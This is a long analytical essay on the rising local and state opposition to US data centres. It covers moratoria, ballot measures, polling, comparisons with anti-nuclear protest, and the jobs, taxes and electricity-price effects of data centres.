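Robert Bryce, a journalist who has covered land-use fights over energy for 16 years, keeps a public database of data centres that governments have rejected or restricted. In *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers*, he counted 9 American cases in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 89 by the third week of May 2026. He includes restrictions as well as outright rejections, so an entry doesn't always mean a company lost its project. His 2026 figures leave out projects that developers withdrew under local pressure (*How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech*, 2026), such as an 800-acre project that Compass Datacenters abandoned in Prince William County, Virginia.

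The news site Heatmap, which Caltech cites, counted only 6 cases in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The two counts differ in level, but both show at least a fourfold increase in a year. Local moratoria have spread too. Gioino reported in May that 69 jurisdictions had enacted one, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that local officials had proposed more than 120, in 38 states.

Companies are still building many data centres. Bryce cites 769 under construction in May, with a combined capacity of 58 gigawatts. Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* puts the number under construction or planned at about 3,000.

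The popular claim that half of the data centres planned for 2026 were delayed or cancelled is poor evidence of what restrictions have done. It combines projects that open three months late with projects that will never be built, and a project can run late because the company is waiting for a transformer, a grid connection or a customer. In May, the Stratos project in Utah had its county's approval but no tenants. Refusals can't account for anything close to half. Even if each of Bryce's 89 cases had stopped a separate project, they would amount to about 3% of the 3,000. Opposition is much more common than refusal, since Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups fighting some 1,500 planned data centres.

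### New York, Texas, Maine and Congress

On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a statewide data centre moratorium, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (DLA Piper, 2026), a law firm's summary, says the order only stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Local governments can still issue their own approvals. The order also exempts applications that the department had already judged complete, and facilities used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing.

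Under the order, New York's pause lasts until the state finishes a general environmental review of data centres, although news reports such as Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026) say it lasts one year. The Public Service Commission published a draft plan for the review in September, covering electricity costs, water, air quality, noise and health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). In November the environmental law group Earthjustice complained that the commission had held only one technical conference, where speakers assumed that fossil fuels would power the data centres until at least 2035 (readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026)).

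New York's legislature wants to go further, and in June it passed a bill that Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, describe as a one-year moratorium on large data centres. DLA Piper says the bill would apply some rules to facilities as small as one megawatt and stricter ones at 5 and 20 megawatts. Developers would have to meet renewable-energy and labour standards, hold public hearings and, for the largest projects, pay for programmes in the host community. The bill was on its way to Hochul on 2 December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

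Texas is a more surprising case because it had courted the industry. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted approvals until state agencies had audited the data centres seeking to join the grid. Nobody knew how long the audit would take (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). President Trump called the pause a mistake, and Abbott defended it by citing the strain on power and water (Jones, *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*, 2026). About 300 large projects could be delayed, but many others fell outside the directive (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

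Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The industry can't expect much relief from the change of governor. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, also reports that the state's new senator wants to end its sales-tax exemption for data centres.

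Maine nearly acted before either state. Its legislature approved a moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, LD 307, according to MultiState. At the time of Caltech's review, at least 18 state legislatures were considering bills to ban data centres, though many of the bills had stalled in committee.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in Congress in March, would halt new data centres above 20 megawatts. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) calls a nationwide moratorium far-fetched.

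### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

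Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. Some of the seven Illinois measures were only advisory, so the votes produced fewer than 40 new bans.

The places that voted were not a random sample either, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already organised or a project is already expected. The 40 victories are therefore weak evidence of opinion in a typical town. Statewide and national polls are better evidence of general opinion, and they also show large majorities against data centres. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

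### What Gallup asked

In the most quoted comparison between data centres and reactors, 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant (Gallup, 2026). Strong opposition was 48% for the data centre and 34% for the nuclear plant. Gallup asked whether people would favour a nuclear plant "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." and a data centre "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." It interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between 2 and 18 March, with a margin of error of four percentage points.

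Each question mentions what the facility is for, and most people find electricity easier to approve of than AI. The 18-point gap may therefore partly reflect people's opinions of electricity and AI rather than what they expect from the buildings.

Most of the gap comes from men, so the finding that Americans would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data centre describes men much better than women. Among men, 38% opposed a local nuclear plant and 68% opposed a data centre. Among women, the figures were 67% and 76%. With roughly 500 people of each sex, the margin of error is about six points, too small to explain such a difference.

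The poll also can't show that data centres are less popular than reactors were at the height of the anti-nuclear movement. Gallup has asked this question about nuclear power in only six years, starting in 2001, and never in the years just after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. The highest opposition it recorded was 63%, in 2001 and 2005, when nuclear power got little news coverage.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* summarises the reasons people gave for their views in a separate web survey in April. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, lost land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Pollution, including noise, was a reason for 16%. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

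### Why people object

These answers suggest that most opponents are worried about the building and its effects on their area. Andy Masley, a blogger who thinks many of the complaints are mistaken, reaches the same conclusion in a review of the polls. He blames years of news coverage that reported alarming figures for water and power without context. He admits that this explanation suits him, and he retracted an argument about a survey on water after a reader showed he had misread the survey.

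His account also fits the Pew Research Center's finding in April that living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). If direct experience of noise or low water pressure were the main cause of opposition, neighbours should be noticeably more hostile than everyone else. Most people seem instead to be judging from what they have read or heard about other places. That information could still be accurate, since the finding doesn't show whether data centres raise bills or drain wells.

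Electricity bills may matter less than the political debate implies. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which people cared more about how a data centre would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. If that is right, companies will struggle to win towns over just by paying for their own power.

Distrust of technology companies is harder to assess. Masley points out that people like most of the companies involved. Only 5% strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, but 22% of Meta. Amazon's warehouses are among the more popular large buildings in the polls he cites. Bryce, by contrast, sees a revolt against a wealthy elite by people who "can’t fight Big Tech online" and so fight it at the zoning board. He cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 30% of Americans had very little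 confidence in large technology companies.

Both findings can be true. Someone may be happy with Amazon's deliveries and still doubt what the company says about the local water supply, especially if it kept its plans secret until shortly before the vote. But Masley's comparison with warehouses makes it unlikely that people oppose data centres mainly to punish their owners.

Fear of AI itself plays a smaller part. In Gallup's April survey, between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI; the exact share is unclear because Gallup published two overlapping categories. Masley adds that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since around ChatGPT's release, whereas views of data centres have changed quickly. In Heatmap's polls, registered voters were evenly split on a local data centre in August 2025, but by May 2026, 21% were in favour and 71% against.

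That argument is weaker than it looks. A steady dislike of AI might have had little effect on local politics until developers proposed buildings that people could vote against. The polls Masley cites also show that AI data centres are less popular than traditional ones, though he suggests that people may just expect them to be bigger. People don't always know why they dislike something, so their stated reasons may understate a general unease about where AI is heading.

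The evidence for a foreign or secretly funded campaign is thin. A conservative group claimed in April that foreign money was behind the movement, and another group, Power the Future, asked two members of Congress for an investigation. Bryce, who shares the industry's worry about losing to China, calls the claims bogus, and Masley thinks the backlash is almost entirely home-grown. The social network X did accuse China of using hundreds of fake accounts to amplify fears of data centres, but many Americans already shared those fears, according to a headline from TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). Companies have run campaigns too. Fortune reports that Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements praising data centres in eight states and Washington, D.C.

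Opponents seem to be driven mainly by expected harm to their area, and a poor opinion of AI and the companies behind it makes them less willing to accept reassurance. This only partly fits the claim that data centres face the same kind of fear as reactors. Water use and noise are ordinary complaints about industrial buildings, and residents can check them far more easily than the probability of a meltdown. But if Masley is right that people greatly overestimate these harms, their mistake resembles the one that nuclear advocates complain about.

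### Two protest movements

The anti-nuclear groups of the 1970s generally wanted to end nuclear power. The Clamshell Alliance fought the Seabrook plant because it was nearby, but its members opposed nuclear power everywhere because they feared accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Opponents of data centres have less in common. According to Spotlight PA, their opposition is a series of separate fights rather than a single movement, and people in Virginia may have different concerns from people in California. Some national figures, such as Sanders, want to slow AI, but a typical local group can succeed without affecting AI.

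The tactics differ too, since Clamshell's members are best known for occupying the construction site at Seabrook, while opponents of data centres mostly go to meetings. About 900 people came to the hearing on Stratos in Box Elder County in May, including 300 who had to stay outside. They chanted until the three commissioners moved to another room and continued on Zoom, and the commissioners then approved the project unanimously. In Pocatello, Idaho, more than 60 people spoke against an AI data centre and three spoke for it, and the hearing examiner denied the permit.

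The main reason for this difference is probably legal. Federal law gives the NRC sole authority over radiation safety, so a town could not reject a reactor on those grounds. States had a little more power. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants, but only because the state had justified it on economic grounds. Local opponents therefore had to argue before federal licensing boards and in the courts, where they could delay a plant for years but rarely stop it. Losing there gave them more reason to trespass at plant sites in protest.

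Opponents of a data centre can often get a direct decision from a council or voters within months. An early decision usually costs the developer less too. The owner of the Seabrook nuclear plant kept spending on construction during the dispute over its cooling tunnels, whereas a company that a zoning board turns down has normally spent only what it needed to secure the land and prepare an application.

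Flanakin calls the campaign against data centres an "anti-nuclear playbook", but similar groups have used the same methods against projects that few people fear. Bryce also keeps a database of rejected wind and solar projects, which had 1,202 entries in May. He finds those conflicts very similar to the ones over data centres, because in both, neighbours of all political parties unite to protect the scenery, their property values and their way of life.

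Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* suggests the campaigns against oil pipelines and fracking as another precedent. Jane Kleeb, who helped lead the fight against the Keystone XL pipeline in Nebraska and now works with opponents of data centres, says her earlier coalitions took years to build. Data-centre opponents have organised much faster. The energy analyst Kevin Book points out that states answered the earlier protests mostly with stricter rules and sometimes higher taxes, and that most fossil-fuel development went ahead even after Keystone XL was cancelled. If data centres follow that pattern, the industry will pay more and grow more slowly in some places but, unlike the American nuclear industry, it will keep building.

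### Local vetoes and a national regulator

A company can escape local vetoes by moving. Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, told Gioino that developers who meet a ban will simply "go somewhere else". How easily they can do so depends on how many places refuse. Suppose a developer applies to one county after another, and each refuses with probability p. The average number of applications needed for one approval is:

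1/(1 − p)

To get one approval, a developer needs an average of 1.25 applications if a fifth of counties refuse, 2 if half refuse, and 10 if nine in ten refuse. Local vetoes therefore have only a modest effect until most counties adopt them, after which each additional refusal matters much more. The effect could become serious sooner than this calculation implies, because few counties have enough power and land, and counties copy one another.

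Rules also vary by place. The table shows what would happen to a proposed 30-megawatt data centre, which is too small for the New York order but large enough for several other measures.

| Place | Measure | Effect on a 30-megawatt project |
|---|---|---|
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban on all data centres | Stops it |
| Conneaut, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | Stops it |
| New York State | Pause on state permits from 50 megawatts | None, though a town may still refuse |
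| South Dakota | State law leaves regulation and bans to local governments | Depends on the location |
| Whole country | Federal bill to halt projects above 20 megawatts | None unless Congress passes it |

Where bans are adopted depends on more than public opinion. Caltech found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, yet 12 Michigan counties had their own bans and only one Texas county did. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, which probably explains much of the difference. This may also help explain why the pressure in Texas reached the governor.

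A national regulator's decisions have much wider effects than a town council's, because a mistake by the NRC affects every reactor in the country. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 forced the AEC to change its procedures and exposed about 90 reactors to new reviews at once. No town council can affect data centres on that scale, and even New York's order affects only one state, where developers and other large users were seeking about 12 gigawatts of grid connections in May.

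A national regulator can employ specialists and weigh effects on the whole country. A town has little reason to consider the people elsewhere who would have used a data centre when it refuses one, or the effect on a power grid that several states share when it approves one for the tax revenue.

A ban on new projects causes none of the rework that made reactors so expensive. New York's bill would exempt data centres already under construction, but Hochul's order does not. A company that has started building could therefore be held up if it needs a state permit and the department had not judged its application complete by July.

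## What does the public gain from a nuclear plant and from a data centre?

The most serious objection to the nuclear comparison is that a reactor supplies electricity, which everyone needs, while a data centre consumes it. In much of the United States, a utility must serve every household in its territory at prices that public officials approve, so a reactor benefits even people who opposed nuclear power. A data-centre company has no similar duty to its neighbours. It chooses its customers and sets its prices, and people living nearby get no better service than customers abroad. The AI Now Institute goes further and sees "a deep lack of evidence of benefits" from the whole build-out. If that is right, the public loses very little when data centres are blocked, whereas it lost a lot when reactors were.

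This objection combines several claims that need separate tests. A benefit can be large without being local, people can receive it without knowing its source, and it can be valuable even though a company sells it.

### One gigawatt of each

A one-gigawatt reactor produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, enough for roughly 750,000 American homes using 10,500 kilowatt-hours each. A gigawatt of data centres uses about the same amount, and single sites are now reaching this size. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. According to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), some planned campuses will draw well over 1,000 megawatts, while the state's largest reactor can produce 950.

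The table gives rough figures for each kind of facility. The sections below explain where they come from.

| | One gigawatt of nuclear power | One gigawatt of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year | Uses about the same |
| Permanent jobs | 360–800 | 500–1,600 |
| Construction workers at the peak | About 4,000 | About 1,500 per building |
| Local taxes | About $16 million a year, including state taxes | About $300 million a year in Loudoun County, Virginia; far less in some places |

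Comparisons with homes are easy to misuse. JLARC equates an 18-megawatt data centre with 4,500 homes, or 250,000 homes per gigawatt, which is a third of the 750,000 given for the reactor. JLARC probably counts what homes draw at busy times, about 4 kilowatts each, whereas the reactor figure uses the yearly average of 1.2 kilowatts. Mixing the two methods makes a reactor seem to supply three times as many homes as could run on the power used by an equally large data centre.

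"Enough for 750,000 homes" also exaggerates what one reactor adds. Without it, those homes would still have electricity, because other plants would burn more fuel or the utility would build something else. So the public gains any saving in cost, along with cleaner air. At the death rates given earlier, the cleaner air would prevent nearly 200 deaths a year if the reactor replaced coal and about 20 if it replaced gas.

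### Jobs

Data centres employ few people for their size, as critics say. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centres. The jobs pay well, at about $100,000 a year on average.

Permanent jobs are a poor reason to prefer a reactor to a data centre, because a reactor doesn't employ many people for its size either. JLARC estimated that Virginia's data centres had just over 8,000 full-time workers in the year to June 2023. They needed about 5 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the state's association of counties. That comes to about 1,600 jobs per gigawatt. New AI campuses probably have fewer,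 because each building draws so much power. A one-gigawatt campus of ten buildings with 50 workers each would employ 500 people. Georgia Power expected about 800 permanent jobs at the two new Vogtle reactors, or roughly 360 per gigawatt. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, gives a range of 500 to 800 jobs for a typical plant.

Jobs are a reason to prefer a factory to a data centre where electricity is too scarce to supply both. The AI Now Institute cites a report by the utility Indiana Michigan Power, in which data centres created a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries. JLARC notes that 18 megawatts, the draw of one of Virginia's smaller new data centres, would also run a mid-sized car assembly plant, which would normally employ well over a thousand people. Where the grid can supply both, the data centre adds a small number of jobs to the factory's.

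Construction employs many more people. A data-centre building takes 12 to 18 months to finish and has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Vogtle had more than 9,000, and the work lasted over a decade. JLARC credits the data-centre industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, just over 1% of the state's employment, but 59,000 of those depend on construction. The total also includes jobs at suppliers and at shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. George Mason University's *STEP Brief 05 Data Centers* (2026) calls employment the "single most misused data-center statistic", because advocates on each side quote only the figure that suits them.

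Construction jobs are more temporary in some places than in others. The AI Now Institute says electricians often travel from project to project, so if a town has only one data centre, most of the wages may leave with them. Northern Virginia has had enough projects for workers to go from one to the next without moving. An electricians' union there told JLARC that its apprenticeship classes had grown from 300 people to 500. But if companies stopped building, most of the 74,000 jobs would disappear within a couple of years.

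The larger workforce at a nuclear site isn't clearly an advantage, because its wages are part of the price of the electricity. The crews who rebuilt parts of Shoreham earned a living, but they would have been more useful building something new. Investment totals are also misleading. Companies invested more than $24 billion in Virginia's data centres in the year to June 2023, but only about a fifth went on construction. Another 68% went on computers and other equipment, mostly from suppliers in other states or abroad.

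### Local taxes

Taxes are the main way data centres bring money to their host communities, and data centres can pay far more in tax than reactors do. Loudoun County, outside Washington, D.C., has the world's highest concentration of data centres. They provided 31% of its local revenue in the year to June 2023, according to JLARC, and now provide almost 40% of its tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), by the Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, puts them at 45% of local taxes in the current budget. The county expects $1.3 billion from them this year (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). It has used the money to build 32 schools, including a $144 million high school, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

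Homeowners have gained too. *Workloads Watts Where They Land Data Center Shifts* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by Loudoun County's economic development office, reports that the county cut its property tax rate from $1.285 to $0.805 per $100 of value over 13 years. Rizer calculates that this saves the owner of an average home $3,531 a year. That figure is probably too high, because he applies the old rate to today's house prices. Local governments often lower the rate when prices rise, so Loudoun might have cut it somewhat even without data centres.

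Loudoun's data centres paid $875 million in local taxes in 2024, according to Independent Women's *Data Centers in Loudoun County VA Created Significant Tax Reductions for Residents* (2026), a page from a conservative advocacy group. The county has about 200 of Virginia's 340 data centres, so if they are of average size, they draw about 3 gigawatts and paid about $300 million per gigawatt. The Nuclear Energy Institute has put the average nuclear plant's state and local taxes at about $16 million a year. That figure is old, but even if it is doubled, Loudoun's data centres pay roughly ten times as much per gigawatt.

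The difference comes mainly from the computers, which Virginia's counties tax as business property. Companies replace them about every five years, so counties regularly have expensive new equipment to tax, while a reactor's main components last for decades and lose value. Data centres also cost a county little to serve. Independent Women claims that Loudoun's data centres pay $26 in taxes for every dollar of public services they receive. The ratio is high partly because data centres employ few people. A factory with thousands of workers would bring more traffic and more schoolchildren.

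Loudoun isn't typical, though. In the five Virginia localities with established data-centre markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to Loudoun's 31%. In neighbouring Prince William County it was 7%, but the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) shows that this revenue grew 77% in a year, to $293.7 million in the 2024 tax year. Tax rates matter as much as the number of buildings. JLARC calculated that $150 million of computers would yield $10.8 million in tax over five years in one Virginia county and $0.4 million in another. Crook County in Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centres, gave up $29 million in property taxes through corporate exemptions in 2024. Meta had donated about $2 million to the county's schools over the previous decade.

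Even a county that taxes data centres well can come to depend on them. Their equipment loses taxable value as it ages, so Loudoun has had to keep approving new buildings to maintain its revenue, and residents increasingly object. One retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them. The county has created a reserve fund, mostly from data-centre taxes, in case revenue declines. Towns with reactors face a similar problem when a plant closes, but they usually have decades to prepare.

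Louisa County, Virginia, has had two nuclear reactors running at North Anna since around 1980, and companies are now building data centres there. In Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*, county supervisors describe a 15% cut in the tax rate and a new elementary school, for which the county has already saved about 60% of the money. After more than 40 years of hosting a nuclear plant, the supervisors evidently still saw room to broaden the tax base.

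### Who pays for the tax breaks

Some of Loudoun's revenue comes indirectly from other taxpayers. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on computers, cooling equipment and generators if the company invests $150 million and creates 50 well-paid jobs, with lower thresholds in poor areas. The exemption was worth $928.6 million in the year to June 2023. Two years later it was worth $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). JLARC has since found that data centres receive most of the state's incentive spending but support few long-term jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

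Two official estimates of the return on this money differ mainly because only one counts local taxes. JLARC found that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up, slightly more than the 41 cents it gets from its average incentive. The Department of Taxation, which includes local taxes, found that the exemption returns $1.70 per dollar. For investments made in the two years to June 2025, the department expects $1.7 billion in state taxes and $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years, against an exemption worth $3.2 billion. State taxes alone would return 53 cents per dollar, close to JLARC's figure. The AI Now Institute's claim that states lose 52 to 70 cents on each dollar also leaves out local property taxes.

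Opponents quoted by Sowers argue that the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. The department's figures don't support that, though they may be too favourable, because data-centre operators reported the numbers and the model counts every existing job as one that the exemption saved. The opponents have a stronger argument about who pays. The exemption mostly reduces the state's revenue, while a few counties collect the property taxes, so families in towns with no data centre help pay for Loudoun's schools.

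The value of the exemption also depends on how many data centres would have come without it. The department assumes that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere. With the exemption, Virginia and its localities gain a net $2.1 billion. Without it, they would collect both the usual taxes and the sales tax on whatever investment still came, which would be worth $8.6 billion if all of it did. The share at which the two policies bring in the same revenue is:

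$2.1 billion ÷ $8.6 billion ≈ 25%

So if more than a quarter of the investment would have come anyway, the exemption lost money. JLARC, which supplied the 90% estimate, acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect precisely. The companies that call the exemption crucial also benefit from it. At least 34 states had similar exemptions in 2024. A data centre that leaves Virginia over taxes will probably open in another state, so the country gains little from this competition between states, and the companies keep much of the money.

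### Local, visible and public benefits

Nuclear plants have always sent nearly all their electricity outside their host towns. JLARC estimates that a town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts. Seabrook, New Hampshire, has fewer residents than that and a reactor of more than 1,100 megawatts, so over 99% of the output leaves town. A household in Boston benefits from the reactor as much as one next to it, but only the household next to it has to worry about evacuation.

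New reactors may offer their neighbours a worse deal than older ones did, and much the same deal as a data centre. The Carnegie Endowment warns that nuclear energy is becoming "a private good", because technology companies are contracting for electricity that would otherwise have supplied homes. Amazon has agreed to buy 1,920 megawatts from Pennsylvania's Susquehanna plant until 2042. Small reactors would also bring fewer jobs than large ones, since factories would make many of the parts. The host community would have to store the used fuel, because the United States has no permanent repository for it.

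The public benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which people can breathe without paying and without leaving less for others. Economists call this a public good. Electricity isn't one, because the utility sells it and can disconnect customers who don't pay. Data centres have no equivalent benefit, and they can make the air worse if their demand for electricity keeps coal plants open. The table separates the main benefits of each facility.

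| Benefit | How large is it? | Is it local? | Can people see where it comes from? | Is it public or sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor's electricity | Enough for 750,000 homes | Hardly | They see the plant, but can't tell whose power it supplies | Sold, often at regulated prices |
| Cleaner air from replacing coal | Large | Partly | Rarely | Public |
| Data-centre taxes | From under 1% to 40% or more of local revenue | Yes | Yes, if tax rates fall | Public |
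| AI services | Large in total, uncertain for one site | No | Users see the service, but not the building | Sold, or free to use |
| Published research that used AI | Potentially very large | No | Rarely | Public |

How visible a benefit is affects its politics more than its value. In Fast Company Middle East's *The real reason people hate AI data centers so much*, a technology journalist argues that AI is nearly invisible, so people who fear it direct their anger at the one part they can see, the data centres. Someone who gets a useful answer from a chatbot doesn't know which data centre produced it, so data centres get little credit for AI's benefits even though they get some of the blame for its harms.

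### What AI gives its users

Supporters reply that data centres benefit the public through what people do with them. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Christian Britschgi argues that AI and robotics could free people from dull and exhausting work, and that early profits point to a more productive economy. He also credits data-centre investment with nearly all of America's economic growth. That argument is weaker, because GDP includes construction spending whether or not the building proves useful, and it included spending on reactors that utilities abandoned half-built.

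The Carolina Journal reports that Klarna, a payments company, saved $60 million and cut response times from 11 minutes to under 2 by using an AI agent for customer service. It also reports that Walmart raised warehouse productivity by 20% by automating storage and retrieval. These are savings for companies, and the public shares in them only if prices fall or service improves. Klarna's customers got faster answers, but it is unknown how much of the $60 million reached them.

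The evidence of what consumers gain is better. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month. The average answer was $98, which comes to roughly the total when multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months. Economic statistics miss most of this value because many people use the tools for free. The total is approximate because people aren't very good at putting a price on such things, but it would have to be many times too high to support the AI Now Institute's view that there is little evidence of benefit.

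AI has also produced public benefits in medicine and forecasting. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the reduced workload is still useful. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Better forecasts can benefit everyone in a storm's path, including people who don't use AI themselves.

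Neither of these successes needs a gigawatt of data centres. The European centre's AI model uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast that the conventional one does, and software that reads mammograms is small by current standards. Supporters who cite them in favour of a huge new campus are crediting it with benefits that much smaller systems can provide. The campus is more likely to train or run large general-purpose models, which write software, answer questions and now produce original mathematics. Its value depends on how much more of that work people want and how useful the work turns out to be.

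### What one more data centre adds

The $97 billion estimate covers all the generative AI that Americans were using, so it doesn't measure what another data centre would add. One gigawatt is less than 2% of the capacity that American companies had under construction in May. If one project failed, its owner would run short of computing power and have to raise prices, limit free use or postpone some training. The owner would presumably give up its least valuable work first, so the public would lose less than the average value of a gigawatt, as it would if a reactor project failed.

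Companies' spending gives some idea of the value they expect from data centres. Industry estimates in 2025 put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at roughly $35 billion to $60 billion, mostly for chips and other equipment. To recover that cost in five years, companies would need $7 billion to $12 billion a year from customers, not counting running costs or profit. The electricity would cost about $400 million a year at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. So investors expect to turn the output of one reactor into services worth about 20 to 30 times as much as the electricity.

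The expected revenue may not arrive. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 for the build-out to be profitable, which is more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. If demand falls short, the last few data centres built will have been a waste. Even if it doesn't, the price of computing leaves out the pollution from generating the electricity and any harm the AI does to people who never bought it. High expected revenue is therefore a good reason to think data centres have some use, but it is a poor measure of how much the public gains from them.

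Training complicates the calculation, because a model trained at one site can serve people everywhere. An extra gigawatt might improve a model that hundreds of millions of people use, or it might only deliver the same improvement a few weeks sooner.

How much the public loses from a refusal also depends on who refuses. JLARC notes that companies can train AI models far from their customers because a short delay in sending data doesn't matter. AI users therefore lose little when one town rejects a data centre. People in that town can keep using the same chatbots, just as people far from Seabrook use its electricity, but they give up the tax revenue. A national ban would leave companies nowhere else in the country to build, so the benefits of AI are a much stronger argument against a national ban than against a local one.

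## Who pays for the burdens that data centres create?

A data centre can raise other people's electricity prices, use their water, keep them awake with noise or pollute their air. Higher prices can affect everyone on the same power grid, and regulators have rules for dividing up those costs. Noise and exhaust affect the neighbours, who seldom get compensation.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

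Electricity prices have to cover fuel and the fixed costs of power stations and lines. A new customer can lower everyone's bills by helping to pay those fixed costs, but can raise bills if the utility has to build expensive new capacity to serve it.

Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a total cost of $2.4 billion, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 4 billion a year. If the utility has spare capacity and can supply the data centre for 9 cents, the average cost falls to 11.5 cents. If the utility has to build new capacity and the added supply costs 15 cents, the average rises to 12.5 cents.

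Households don't necessarily pay the average. If the data centre costs 9 cents to serve but negotiates a price of 7 cents, the other customers have to cover an $80 million shortfall, which raises their price to 12.4 cents even though the average cost has fallen. If the data centre pays 10 cents, their price falls to 11.8 cents. Other customers gain only if the data centre pays more than it adds to the utility's costs.

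In wholesale electricity markets, all generators usually receive the price of the most expensive one the grid needs at that moment. A data centre that forces the grid to start an old gas plant can therefore raise the price of power from every other plant too.

Capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available in the busiest hours, work in a similar way. At PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., the auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to $270 for the year starting in June 2025. That is an increase from about $11 a year to $99 for each kilowatt a household draws in the busiest hours. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's cost, or 63%, to existing and expected data centres.

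The third way is through shared upgrades to the grid. Suppose a data centre needs new lines and substations that cost $100 million a year. If two million households carry the whole cost, each pays $50 a year. Regulators can easily assign the cost of a substation at the data centre's gate, but Paullin (2026) points out in *Are data centers really paying their share?* that the cost of regional upgrades is harder to assign. A line that serves one data centre may also relieve congestion for a million other people.

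### What has happened to electricity prices

Most studies of the years up to 2024 find that data centres had little effect on electricity prices or lowered them. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, make the strongest attempt to show cause and effect. Comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose places where power was going to stay cheap anyway. The economists therefore used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, which should affect where data centres go but have no effect of its own on electricity prices. They estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6%.

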